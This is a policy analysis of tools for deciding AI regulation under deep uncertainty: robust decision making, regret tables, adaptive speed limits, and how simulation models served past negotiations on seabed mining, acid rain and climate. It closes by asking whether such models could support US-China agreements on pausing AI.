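Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this situation deep uncertainty in their RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. It means that analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, which model describes the system, how likely different values of its inputs are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. People disagree about all three in AI policy. Forecasters dispute the shape of the growth curve, estimates of the risk range from 5 to 75 percent, and Bostrom's best launch date for superintelligence depends on whether future generations count.

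### Robust decision making

The method that Lempert and colleagues propose is robust decision making. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Analysts collect the possible policies, the uncertain quantities, the ways these might be related, and the standards by which different people would judge the result.
2. They write a program that generates scenarios, each of which combines one policy with one possible future.
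3. They compare the policies across hundreds to millions of scenarios and pick a promising one.
4. A computer searches for futures in which that policy does badly.
5. The analysts change the policy to deal with those failures, then search again.
6. They report the failures that remain, and how likely these would have to be to justify a different policy.

They compare policies by regret:

regret = best result available in a given future − result of the chosen policy in that future.

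A robust policy has low regret in most futures and by most people's standards. Lempert and colleagues consider it more dangerous to leave out an important future than to include an impossible one, since people can examine and delete an impossible future if it affects the conclusion.

They demonstrated the method on Wonderland, a system-dynamics model of population, the economy and the environment over the twenty-first century. They began with 16 policies, each of which sped up the decline in pollution per unit of output by a fixed amount. Every policy failed badly in a wide range of futures on at least one of four measures of human welfare. A slight speed-up was too weak when the economy grew quickly, and a crash programme was an overreaction when the problem would largely have gone away without it.

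They then tried a policy with a target of keeping emissions per unit of output from rising after 2010. It looked robust until a search from 500 random starting points found a future in which cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and the target ruined those countries' economies. A third policy, Safety Valve, relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1 percent of output. It did well in nearly all futures, but failed in one where growth was fast, cutting pollution was expensive and people were extremely sensitive to pollution. In that future, the cost limit let pollution rise, which led to epidemics.

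Lempert and colleagues present this as a demonstration and don't recommend any environmental policy. Governments have used similar methods for real planning. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages water in the western United States, began exploring them in 2012 for a study of water supply and demand in the Colorado River Basin.

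Safety Valve works partly because governments in the model check the cost every year and respond at once. Real governments may be slower. Lempert and colleagues warn that officials sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off a hard choice, which would lengthen the action delay.

### Regret in a comparison of AI rules

None of the AI models discussed so far covers all six steps. But Gan calculated the risk of catastrophe under four rules and five assumptions about safety research, which is enough to work out each rule's regret.

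| Safety research | Compute floors | Pause with safety work | Ceiling | Lag on research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 0 | 4 | 49 | 52 |
| Half as productive | 0 | 0 | 56 | 41 |
| Half of early knowledge lost | 0 | 5 | 49 | 47 |
| Productivity triples during takeoff | 2 | 10 | 0 | 46 |
| More productive as compute grows | 3 | 6 | 0 | 38 |
| Largest regret | 3 | 10 | 56 | 52 |

*Regret in percentage points of catastrophe risk, compared with the best of the four rules in each row.*

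A regulator who did not know which row was true could choose compute floors and never be more than 3 points worse off than with the best rule. That conclusion depends on which rows the table includes. If it also included the case in which safety research achieves nothing, compute floors could be up to about 10 points worse than the best rule, the same as the pause. The table also measures only the risk of catastrophe, so someone who cared about lost services as well would need a second table.

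### Choosing a start date

Regret can also help in deciding when to act. In the capacity-limiter example, strong enough regulation eventually stops capacity from growing, but capacity rises further if regulation starts late. Suppose a government can start regulating now, in six months or in a year, and doesn't know whether the regulatory response will be medium (k = 1.5) or strong (k = 3).

If early action does no harm, starting now is best in both cases. But early action might deprive people of useful services, or produce bad rules because legislators have little evidence. Let c be the harm from starting six months earlier, measured in the same units as the rise in capacity. Starting now then does 2c of harm, starting in six months does c, and starting in a year does none. The table shows the regrets when c is 1.5.

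| Start | Rise, medium response | Rise, strong response | Regret, medium | Regret, strong | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| In six months | 3.95 | 1.47 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| In a year | 7.15 | 3.08 | 2.15 | 0.10 | 2.15 |

With a strong response, for example, starting now gives a total loss of 0.50 + 3.00 = 3.50. Starting in six months gives 1.47 + 1.50 = 2.97, which is the lowest of the three, so the regret of starting now is 0.53.

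The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is starting in six months, by a narrow margin. At costs near this level, the largest regret is c − 0.97 for starting now and 1.95 − c for starting in six months. These are equal when c is 1.46, so the rule picks starting now below that cost, starting in six months between 1.46 and 2.41, and waiting a year above 2.41.

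These thresholds are easy to calculate, but lost services are hard to express in units of capacity. Someone has to decide how much harm a unit of capacity does, and people will disagree about that too.

The last step of robust decision making expresses the remaining disagreement in probabilities. When c is 1.5, starting now has the lowest expected loss if a medium response is more than 54 percent likely. Two officials who put that probability at 40 and 70 percent would know that this estimate is where they disagree.

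### Which cases count

Minimax regret ignores how likely each case is, so adding one case can change the choice. If the government also considers a weak response (k = 1.1), the rule favours starting now until c reaches 3.24, more than twice the earlier threshold. If it considers a response that slows growth but can never stop it (0 < k ≤ 1), the harm from waiting grows without limit, so the rule favours starting now however large c is.

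The rule comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that it can give too much weight to an unlikely disaster, that a possibility one person believes in counts as much as one everybody believes in, and that participants can change the result by misstating their beliefs. In a negotiation about AI, a party that wanted early action could insist on including very weak responses, while an opponent could insist on very high costs. Robust decision making reduces this problem by testing policies against many futures and standards, and by reporting where the chosen policy fails.

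Even a very large set of simulated futures depends on how widely the modeller varies each quantity and whether the quantities vary independently. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, a study of the Colorado River Basin, argues that these choices could change which policies look most robust. The same could happen in an AI model. If compute and research speed varied independently, many futures would combine very little compute with very fast research. Compute limits would look useless in those futures, but the futures themselves might be impossible if research needs a lot of compute.

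### Adaptive speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) use mathematics instead of a large set of simulations. They ask which rule gives society the best guaranteed result when a regulator doesn't know what an AI company has learned or how much the company cares about harm to others.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or dangerous. People can find out which by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up is risky because it can't be reversed, and waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gives more weight to gains or less weight to losses than society does.

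Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology by each date and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. It sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information.

The proof first supposes that the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than direct control by the regulator, so no rule can guarantee society more than direct control would achieve. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that society does at least as well under the cap as under this direct control, whatever else the company knows.

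Suppose, as an invented example, that society gains 2 if the technology is beneficial and loses 4 if it is dangerous, while the company gains 3 or loses 1 in the same two cases. Society would want to stop once the probability of danger exceeded one third, but the company would stop only above three quarters. A company that stops before it reaches the cap must therefore have learned something bad enough that society would want to stop too.

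A tax lacks this guarantee. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the worst case under a simple tax on research is a company that learns nothing at first. Later, bad news may arrive, but as long as it doesn't, the company is indifferent between continuing and stopping.

The adaptive limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never reaches a point where a different rule would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has both this property and the best guarantee, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Their results still hold if people can make a dangerous technology safe over time, as long as doing so doesn't become easier at larger scale.

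The guarantee covers every way the company might learn, but it leaves out other possibilities. A company that feared lawsuits more than society feared the harm might hold back a beneficial technology, and a cap couldn't prevent that. The model has no rival country, so society never loses its lead by progressing slowly. The regulator also starts with a definite probability that the technology is dangerous. Two regulators who disagreed about that probability could set very different caps, and the theorem can't be used to determine which of them is right. Similarly, Gan's guarantee holds only if safety research is at least as productive as the regulator assumes.

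The model also omits action delay, because the regulator can adjust the cap as soon as evidence arrives. If each adjustment took a year, companies would scale up under a cap based on year-old evidence. Amodei's proposed waiting period, which an agency could lengthen, would work like an adaptive limit only if the agency could act quickly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. Writing in June 2026, they thought AI might still be some distance from needing any policy action.

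### Rules for responsible modelling

During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, 22 researchers set out five rules for models that inform policy. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, ask modellers to mind:

- the assumptions, by varying everything uncertain at the same time and reporting how much the results change
- the hubris, by leaving out detail that adds more error than insight
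- the framing, by matching the model to its purpose and being open about the values built into it
- the consequences, by avoiding precise numbers that create false certainty
- the unknowns, by admitting what nobody knows

Their example of hubris is a US model of the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain. It had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but its estimate of a key quantity, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. They cite Imperial College's forecast of 510,000 deaths as an example of false certainty because the modellers' own analysis, which varied only one parameter, gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.

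The rule about assumptions matters for Gan's model of a pause agreement. A two-month restart delay moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If monitoring instead costs 50 percent more, cooperation ends shortly before month 6. If both changes apply, there can be no agreement, because the countries would need a response window of 10.3 months and would have only 10 even on the first day. An analyst who tested the changes only separately might wrongly conclude that the agreement would last at least five months.

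Gan's paper on risk ceilings partly follows the rule about unknowns. Gan acknowledges that safety productivity is uncertain and provides a version of the model that readers can run in a web browser. But enforcing the ceiling requires another number that nobody knows, the monthly hazard of catastrophe, which Gan would have outside assessors judge. To enforce compute floors, Gan says, a regulator would have to observe how the lab uses its compute and what safety research it publishes.

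Saltelli and colleagues think experts should have the courage to tell politicians that "there is no number-answer to your question", as the US government epidemiologist Anthony Fauci once did. Assessors may have to say the same if a regulator asks whether a new model's hazard is 1 or 2 percent a month, so a law that relied on a hazard ceiling would need to state what happens when they can't give a number.

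## Have simulation models given negotiators a shared picture before?

A model whose structure is disputed can still help negotiators if every side is willing to work from it. Governments have used simulation models in talks about deep-seabed mining, acid rain in Europe and climate change. They reached detailed agreements on seabed mining and acid rain after working with a model. Climate negotiators have had a fast simulator since 2009, but national pledges have remained well short of the agreed goal.

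### Pricing a mine that nobody had built

In the 1970s, delegates to a United Nations conference on the law of the sea had to decide what companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. Nobody had run a commercial mine there, though enthusiasts claimed that the minerals were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The delegates risked setting the charge so high that no company would mine, leaving developing countries with no revenue to share, or so low that those countries lost a large amount of money.

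A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, published a cost model of deep-ocean mining in 1978. A model of this kind adds up a mine's yearly revenues, costs and taxes and finds its internal rate of return, the interest rate r at which the project would just break even:

Σ (revenue − costs − payments in year t)/(1 + r)^t = 0.

Delegates could compare proposals by changing the payments and seeing how r changed. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the group on financial terms, reported that his experts could not have continued without an agreed set of assumptions, which the MIT model provided.

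The team had not designed its model for the conference. The model had the American tax system built in, and the team had paid little attention to the financial terms of a future treaty. This turned out to help, because it made the model look independent.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1981) examines four negotiations that used models. When a model seems independent and credible, it can help the parties learn, set an agenda and find joint gains. It can also let a delegate leave an entrenched position, because being convinced by a model's results is easier than conceding to an opponent.

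Parties can make joint gains even if they never agree on a forecast. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that Sebenius explained the financial terms partly by differences in how likely the parties thought various outcomes were and how much they disliked risk. In an invented example, a mine will earn a profit of either 10 or 50. The mining company thinks the low profit is 80 percent likely, and developing countries think the high profit is 80 percent likely.

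| Share of profit paid | Payment the company expects | Payment developing countries expect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent in both cases | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 percent of a low profit, 30 percent of a high one | 3.4 | 12.1 |

Both sides prefer the second arrangement, because each thinks the other is wrong about the profit. A shared model lets them calculate what each proposal would pay in each case without having to agree on which case will happen.

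The evidence that the MIT model mattered comes mostly from people who took part. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, write that it helped bring consensus, but Nyhart had led the project. Sebenius was involved too. In 1979 he and Lance Antrim, one of the model's builders, wrote the conference an informal paper on a Norwegian proposal. Koh's report is stronger evidence because he had to bring all sides together and had not built the model, although as chairman he also had reason to praise the method behind his compromise.

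The agreement on payments did not stop the United States from rejecting the treaty. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) analyses both the financial bargain and the rejection. In 1994, governments reached a further agreement on seabed mining that set aside the detailed payment terms, and no mine ever paid the charges that the model had helped to settle.

### The same question forty years later

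The treaty created the International Seabed Authority, which has spent years trying to set new payment terms. MIT researchers built another financial model, this time for the negotiation itself, but negotiators accepted it as a shared basis for discussion less readily than the earlier one.

By 2019 the delegates had four models to choose from. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) lists proposals from MIT, the German economics ministry, a Chinese university and the African Group, a bloc of African states. The models were broadly similar, with royalties ranging from 2 to 20 percent. Delegates also disputed the cobalt and nickel prices MIT had assumed, according to DSM Observer's *Negotiations continue over the Financial Model* (2020). The MIT team asked for comments on its assumptions and reviewed them in *Report to the International Seabed Authority* (Kirchain, Roth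 and colleagues, 2020).

Some of the disagreement was technical. The African Group (2022) accepted MIT's finding that the models used much the same method. With a royalty of 2 percent at first and 4 percent later, its own model gave miners a return of 27 percent, higher than MIT's figure. The group attributed the gap mainly to different assumptions about how quickly a mine reaches full production.

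Such an assumption can easily have a large effect. A hypothetical mine that costs 100 and then earns 30 a year for 20 years has a return of about 30 percent. If it earns only 10 in the first year and 20 in the second, the return drops to 24 percent. A delegate who wanted miners to earn 25 percent would raise the royalty in the first case and lower it in the second.

Comparing the models can reveal a difference like this, and engineers can then argue about how fast production is likely to grow. But the delegates also disagreed about what the payments were for. In its main submission, the African Group (2022) argued that mining uses up resources that belong to all of humanity, and that if companies can't afford fair compensation, mining should wait until they can. Calculating a rate of return can't show whether that principle is right. RNRF's *A Comprehensive Approach to the Payment Mechanism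 for Deep Seabed Mining* summarises a similar criticism, that the talks had favoured a model designed to make mining possible over one designed to compensate for the loss.

MIT's researchers later made fairness their starting point. Roth, Kirchain and Moore (2023), in *Financial Payment System for Deep Sea Mining of Polymetallic Nodules*, compare ways to equalise the burden on miners whose sponsoring countries tax companies at different rates. Their model can find rates that meet a goal under any of the payment systems, but somebody has to set the goal first. In March 2026 the Authority's council was still considering the basic royalty, an additional royalty for environmental costs and the equalisation measure (IGF, *System Of Payment For The Exploitation Of Mineral Resources In The Area*, 2026).

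The second model may have had less authority because MIT built it for the talks, because rival models existed, or because the dispute had become about values. Two negotiations are too few to show how much each of these mattered.

### RAINS and the sulphur protocol

Sulphur dioxide from power stations returns to the ground as acid, often in another country. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions or exports by at least 30 percent by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* points out that they did so without an integrated model. A uniform cut is easy to understand, but it ignores where the acid falls and what each country would have to pay.

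RAINS, short for Regional Acidification Information and Simulation, was built to include both. Its builders worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna, which had members from both sides of the Cold War. *Acidification in Europe*, by Alcamo, Hordijk and Mäkelä, describes the model's linked parts. One calculates each country's emissions, another the cost of reducing them, and a third where the wind carries the sulphur. Others estimate the effects on soils, groundwater, lakes and forests. The model ran on a personal computer, and users could try their own scenarios.

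For the next sulphur protocol, IIASA used RAINS in "optimization mode" (IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*). In this mode the user sets limits on acid deposition, and the computer searches for the cheapest way to meet them. In outline, it solves

minimise Σ cᵢ(xᵢ), subject to Σ tᵢⱼ·(Eᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ Lⱼ for every place j.

Here Eᵢ is country i's emissions, xᵢ is the amount it cuts and cᵢ is what the cut costs. The fraction of country i's emissions that lands in place j is tᵢⱼ, and Lⱼ is the limit there.

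Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units and can cut emissions at a cost of 1 per unit. A lake receives 40 percent of A's emissions and 10 percent of B's, or 50 units in total. If both countries cut by 30 percent, the lake receives 35 units and the total cost is 60. If A alone cuts 37.5 units, the lake also receives 35, but the total cost is 37.5.

The cheaper plan raises A's bill from 30 to 37.5 and reduces B's to zero. A government in A might reasonably object, and the optimisation does not address this objection because it minimises total cost regardless of who pays. Castells and Ravetz found that the builders and users of RAINS fully recognised the model's limits, but that questions of uncertainty, distribution and ethics remained unresolved.

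Countries signed the new protocol in Oslo in June 1994. According to IIASA's *LRTAP overview*, negotiators adopted cost-effectiveness as the guiding principle for sharing out the cuts. RAINS was again a basis for the protocol signed in Gothenburg in 1999, which covered four pollutants, and IIASA used a successor, GAINS, for the 2012 revision. IIASA became the official modelling centre for the convention behind these protocols and still prepares regular reports for its negotiators.

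IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that the agreement on several pollutants "could not have been negotiated" without such a model. This is hard to check, and much of the literature comes from people who worked on RAINS. Leen Hordijk led the project that developed the model, and Markus Amann later led the research. Both also wrote about its use, for example in *Using computer models in international negotiations* (Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann, 1999). Outside researchers do confirm that negotiators used the model. *Use of Scientific Inputs for Environmental Policy-Making* (1995), from the European Commission's research centre, discusses its role in the Oslo talks.

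The clearest sign that the model influenced the negotiations is that the form of the agreement changed. Governments had agreed on a uniform cut without an integrated model, and could probably have negotiated another. Basing cuts on where the acid falls requires tracing emissions across a continent and comparing a very large number of combinations of cuts, which delegates could not have done by hand.

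### C-ROADS and the climate talks

Climate negotiators had plenty of models by 2009, but the large ones took too long to run during a meeting. The proposals were also hard to compare. For example, if a country's emissions rose from 100 in 1990 to 120 in 2005, a promise to cut them 20 percent below the 2005 level would bring them to 96, only 4 percent below 1990. *Management flight simulators to support climate negotiations* (Sterman, Fiddaman and colleagues, 2012) cites a report that delegates at a meeting in Bonn complained that their heads were spinning.

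Sterman's team built C-ROADS, which runs in about a second on a laptop. Users enter emissions for up to 15 countries and blocs, and the model calculates greenhouse gas concentrations, warming, sea-level rise and ocean acidity until 2100. It is a system-dynamics model, in which carbon moves between stocks in the air, plants, soils and five layers of ocean.

The C-ROADS team tested the model against measurements going back to 1850, and its average error for carbon dioxide concentration was 0.63 percent. Its projections of warming by 2100 differed from those of the United Nations climate panel by less than 0.1 degrees on average. C-ROADS is therefore fast and still close to the science that governments had already accepted.

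Carbon dioxide concentrations keep rising as long as emissions exceed what oceans and plants absorb. Many people expect concentrations to level off once emissions stop rising, a mistake about stocks and flows that the model also corrects. When Sterman and colleagues simulated the pledges that countries had confirmed by December 2011, emissions nearly levelled off by 2080 but concentrations continued to climb.

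| Scenario, as of December 2011 | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 146 | 5.0 °C |
| Confirmed pledges | 121 | 4.5 °C |
| Confirmed and possible pledges | 74 | 3.5 °C |
| The same, with emissions still falling after the pledges end | 60 | 3.3 °C |
| Path that meets the 2-degree goal | 11 | 2.0 °C |

*Emissions of all greenhouse gases, converted to carbon dioxide.*

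There is good evidence that American officials used C-ROADS. Jones (2009), one of its developers, reports that US negotiator Jonathan Pershing named it when someone at the Barcelona talks asked how his team calculated climate impacts. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, later confirmed that he and others on the climate team had used it, in a statement published by Vensim, the maker of the software behind the model. Sterman and colleagues add that the State Department learned to run the model on its own and used it to analyse other countries' proposals.

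The evidence from China is less direct. Sterman and colleagues report that the model was used there through Tsinghua University, which added detail on individual provinces. *C-ROADS Climate Simulation*, by Jones, Fiddaman and colleagues, claims that the Chinese government uses the model at the top levels, but Tsinghua's work with the model doesn't show that ministers relied on it.

An effect on what countries agreed to is harder to find. The Dartmouth's *Climate simulator plays role in COP15* (2010) credits C-ROADS with a key role at the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, providing analysis during the talks. But the conference produced voluntary pledges instead of a binding treaty, and the pledges were too weak to meet the 2-degree goal. The United Nations Environment Programme used C-ROADS results in its reports on this gap. Negotiators could see the shortfall more clearly, but this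 did not commit any government to larger cuts.

Climate Interactive says its *C-ROADS* model now has more than 440,000 users and lists climate negotiators among the main ones. It is unclear from that figure how many users are negotiators or whether the model changes what they offer.

C-ROADS avoids some disputes by leaving out the cost of emission cuts and the damage from warming. Sterman and colleagues omitted both because the data are weak and the subject is contentious, and they found that negotiators liked entering pledges directly. A second simulator, En-ROADS, includes energy demand, prices, technology and the slow replacement of power plants, and runs almost as fast. Users choose policies, and the model calculates the resulting emissions. Choosing policies is closer to the decisions governments actually make, but the results depend on economic relations that are harder to check than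 the carbon cycle, a weakness that critics of climate-economy models have stressed.

### What a simulated negotiation teaches

The best measurements come from World Climate, a role-play in which participants represent countries or blocs at the climate talks. Each delegation gives a speech and makes a pledge, and the organiser enters the pledges into C-ROADS. In its developers' experience, the first round always misses the goal, often with about 3.3 degrees of warming. The participants then ask why and negotiate again.

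*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, 42 percent returned usable answers to both surveys. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size is the change divided by the typical spread of scores, and researchers generally call 0.3 small and 0.5 medium.

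| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that people cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knows its impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Feels urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feels hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These are modest gains from a session of up to three hours. Scores improved most on understanding accumulation, though half the participants still got it wrong afterwards. People whose sense of urgency or hope grew more also tended to report a larger increase in their intention to act, but people who learned more did not. If the same is true of negotiators, a model that only informs them may not change what they are willing to offer.

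Some results suggest the exercise can reach sceptical people. Among American participants who opposed government regulation of markets, the score for knowing that people cause climate change rose from 0.65 to 0.83. Before the session, they scored lower than supporters of regulation on this question and on urgency, but afterwards the differences were no longer statistically significant.

The study also has weaknesses. It compared the same people before and after a session, with no control group, and members of the project team ran 29 of the 39 sessions. Participants could probably guess which answers the organisers hoped for. More than half had chosen to attend, but Rooney-Varga and colleagues found similar gains among those who had to take part for an unrelated course, which makes self-selection a less likely explanation.

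The reported gains were much larger among people who started with low scores. In the lowest third, the intention to act rose from 0.61 to 0.72, while in the highest third it fell from 0.97 to 0.95. Part of this pattern would appear even if the session had no effect, because people who give unusually low or high answers once tend to be closer to the average the next time. This doesn't affect the gains for the whole group.

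Most participants were students, teachers or members of the public, and the second survey came within days. The study therefore can't show whether attitudes lasted or whether people later acted on them. It also didn't measure the agreements that groups reached. Even an improvement from round to round would be weak evidence about real negotiations, because a student who pledges to close India's coal plants doesn't answer to Indian voters. MIT's *Role-Playing Action on Climate Change* reports that European policymakers and US State Department staff have tried the exercise, but it gives no evidence that they changed their positions afterwards.

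### When negotiators accept a model

All three models came from research institutions that took no part in the negotiations. Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, adds that every party has to accept the model, understand it and feel that it is partly their own. Nyhart and Samarasan recommend that parties build a model together, because this exposes unrealistic private assumptions and shifts attention from positions to issues. They present this as an argument to be tested, not a research finding.

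Parties may trust an outsider's model because no opponent shaped it, yet feel no attachment to it because they didn't shape it either. A model they build together may become one more thing to bargain over. C-ROADS deals with this by having scientists supply the climate equations while each party enters its own emissions. Users can also change disputed settings, such as how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes.

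| | Seabed mining, 1970s | Acid rain, 1994 | Climate, since 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | MIT, for another purpose | IIASA, with members from East and West | MIT and partner organisations |
| Question | What return would a mine earn under these charges? | What is the cheapest way to meet these acid limits? | How much warming would these emissions cause? |
| Basis for checking | Engineering estimates, with no commercial mine to compare | Emissions data and research on soils and lakes | Climate records since 1850 and larger models |
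| What users could change | Payment terms | Scenarios and limits on acid | Emissions and disputed climate settings |
| Left to the parties | Who deserves the revenue | Who should pay | Who should cut, and at what cost |
| Outcome | Agreed terms that never applied | Cuts that differed by country | Pledges that missed the goal |

Checkable science helped in the acid rain and climate negotiations, but the seabed case shows that negotiators may accept a model even when little of the science behind it can be checked. Delegates had no working mine to compare the MIT model with. They needed common assumptions, and they got them from a source that none of them controlled.

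The narrowness of the question probably mattered at least as much. Each model calculated the consequences of a proposal, and the parties judged for themselves whether those consequences were fair. When seabed negotiators later asked what would compensate humanity for its lost minerals, further modelling could not answer the question. *The computer as mediator* had warned in 1981 that the reasoning that models provide may be irrelevant when basic values clash.

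### Did the models change anything?

A sceptic would say that governments agreed when it suited them and used a model to justify the result. Several facts fit this reading. Governments used no integrated model when they cut sulphur in 1985 or when they wrote the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer. The United States accepted years of work on the seabed model and then rejected the treaty. Climate negotiators could calculate the shortfall in their pledges within a second but did not close it.

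The choice of model can also reflect interests. Some countries start an environmental policy because the problem concerns them and they already have the technology, models and expertise. Castells and Ravetz distinguish these countries from latecomers, which mostly experience the policy as a constraint. Their example is Spain's part in the sulphur talks. Even a technically sound model may address a question that the latecomer did not choose.

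But interests alone don't explain how much each country agreed to cut. A government that wants less acid rain has a reason to support cuts somewhere in Europe, but that reason doesn't determine how to divide them among two dozen countries. RAINS supplied a specific division. A historian could test its influence by comparing the cuts each country had planned before it saw the model's results, the cuts the model assigned to it, and the cuts it signed. Where the model's figures differed from the earlier plans, the sceptic would be right if countries signed what they had already planned. If the signed cuts moved towards the model's figures, RAINS probably changed the terms.

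Even a model that only justifies a result may make agreement easier. A minister who has given way to a foreign rival has to explain why to voters and colleagues at home, and a calculation by an outside institute is easier to defend than a concession. This works only if people at home trust the institute too.

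## Could a simulation model serve negotiators on AI?

Like the delegates in the seabed and acid rain talks, negotiators on AI could probably use a model to answer narrow questions, such as how quickly inspectors would find a secret programme. They are much less likely to accept a model that estimates the risk of catastrophe, because nobody can measure that risk and each government would have reasons to prefer a higher or lower figure.

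### Conditions for acceptance

Negotiators on both sides need quantities they can measure. Computing power comes closest, because inspectors can count chips and audit data centres. Other quantities are harder to check. Gan notes that a regulator enforcing a lag on research models would have to know which model a lab's researchers are using. To enforce a pause with safety work, it would have to confirm that the freed compute goes to safety research. Even with inside access, METR could give only a wide range for the pace of progress at Anthropic, and the monthly hazard of catastrophe can't be measured at all.

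Negotiators also need to trust whoever builds the model. RAINS came from an institute with members from both sides of the Cold War. By contrast, Gan works at an American university, Anthropic sells AI, and the AI Safety Camp team set out to inform a campaign for a pause. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed experts about who should govern AI. The experts ranked companies lowest, largely because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. They trusted academics and civil society groups most, but thought these groups had too little power to shape outcomes.

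How a model was made can also affect trust. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the text, and says he checked all of it himself. A Chinese delegation might want its own programmers to rebuild the model, and the published equations would help them do so. The delegation might still reject some inputs, such as Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Few governments would accept that description of themselves without evidence.

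Data for such a model would also be hard to get. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report, and governments would have even more to hide, since information that proves compliance can also reveal military strengths and weaknesses. Gan's cost of monitoring covers resources but not this loss of security. If the loss were as large for each country as the cost of inspections, the total would double, and no agreement would be possible in his example.

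Finally, a model can help negotiators only with questions that can be answered by calculation. For example, they could use one to estimate how long a secret programme would need to overtake a paused rival, given assumptions about compute and copying. A government would still have to decide how much risk of falling behind to accept in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Tools that anyone can run

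Gan provides a browser version of each of his two models, one on risk ceilings and one on pause agreements. The AI Safety Camp team did more to design for non-specialists, choosing the sliders for *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* with activist organisations and policymakers in mind. Users who want to change parameters that don't have sliders must edit the diagram or its code.

A negotiator can change a number in seconds but might need a programmer to add a missing feedback loop. Since many disputes about AI concern the model's structure, whoever maintains it would have a lot of influence. The camp team sees its model as an educational resource first and a research product second, which seems fair given what the model can do now.

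Other tools cover the economy. *GATE* lets researchers and policymakers vary assumptions about AI development, technology, preferences and economic frictions. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, users enter their own predictions about AI capabilities and see what these would mean for US jobs, growth and unemployment. The website of *AI 2040: Plan A* includes an Economic Growth Explorer. Tools like these might help negotiators estimate the economic cost of a slowdown, but they don't estimate its effect on the danger.

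American officials confirmed that they had used C-ROADS. The camp team's post mentions policymakers only as an intended audience, which doesn't show that any of them use the team's tool.

### A proposal to test

Negotiators could use a model to examine *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal by the AI Futures Project. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Meanwhile, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, the extra time is meant for solving alignment, sharing the benefits and preventing a few people from holding all the power.

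The agreement in *Introducing Plan A* relies on counting chips. Each country would move its chips to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country could install and inspect monitoring equipment, which would take one or two years to develop. Other auditors would watch the chip factories. With these measures, the United States could supposedly account for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

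Gan's growth equation gives a rough idea of what the missing 1.5 percent could do. Normally, half of a lab's compute goes to capability research. If China put all its hidden chips into that research, the secret programme would have 3 percent of the usual research compute. In the equation, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the programme would work at 17 percent of the usual speed. If inspectors missed 5 percent of the chips, it would work at 32 percent. If speed instead rose in direct proportion to compute, the figures would be 3 and 10 percent. A secret programme could also use the published research, which would leave it less to discover.

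The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction, but it does present what happens after governments adopt the plan as a prediction. The group tests a policy by writing a detailed story in which the policy succeeds and looking for points where the story becomes implausible. This can expose a missing step, but a story follows only one path, while researchers can rerun a simulation with different assumptions.

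Some readers find the politics the least convincing part. A columnist at Semafor wrote that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo told him that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that others might turn it into a more appealing plan. A commenter on the project's announcement doubted that politicians would accept its view of AI and China by 2028, and asked why the scenario leaves out the possibility of a government takeover of the AI companies.

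### What people do in a role-play

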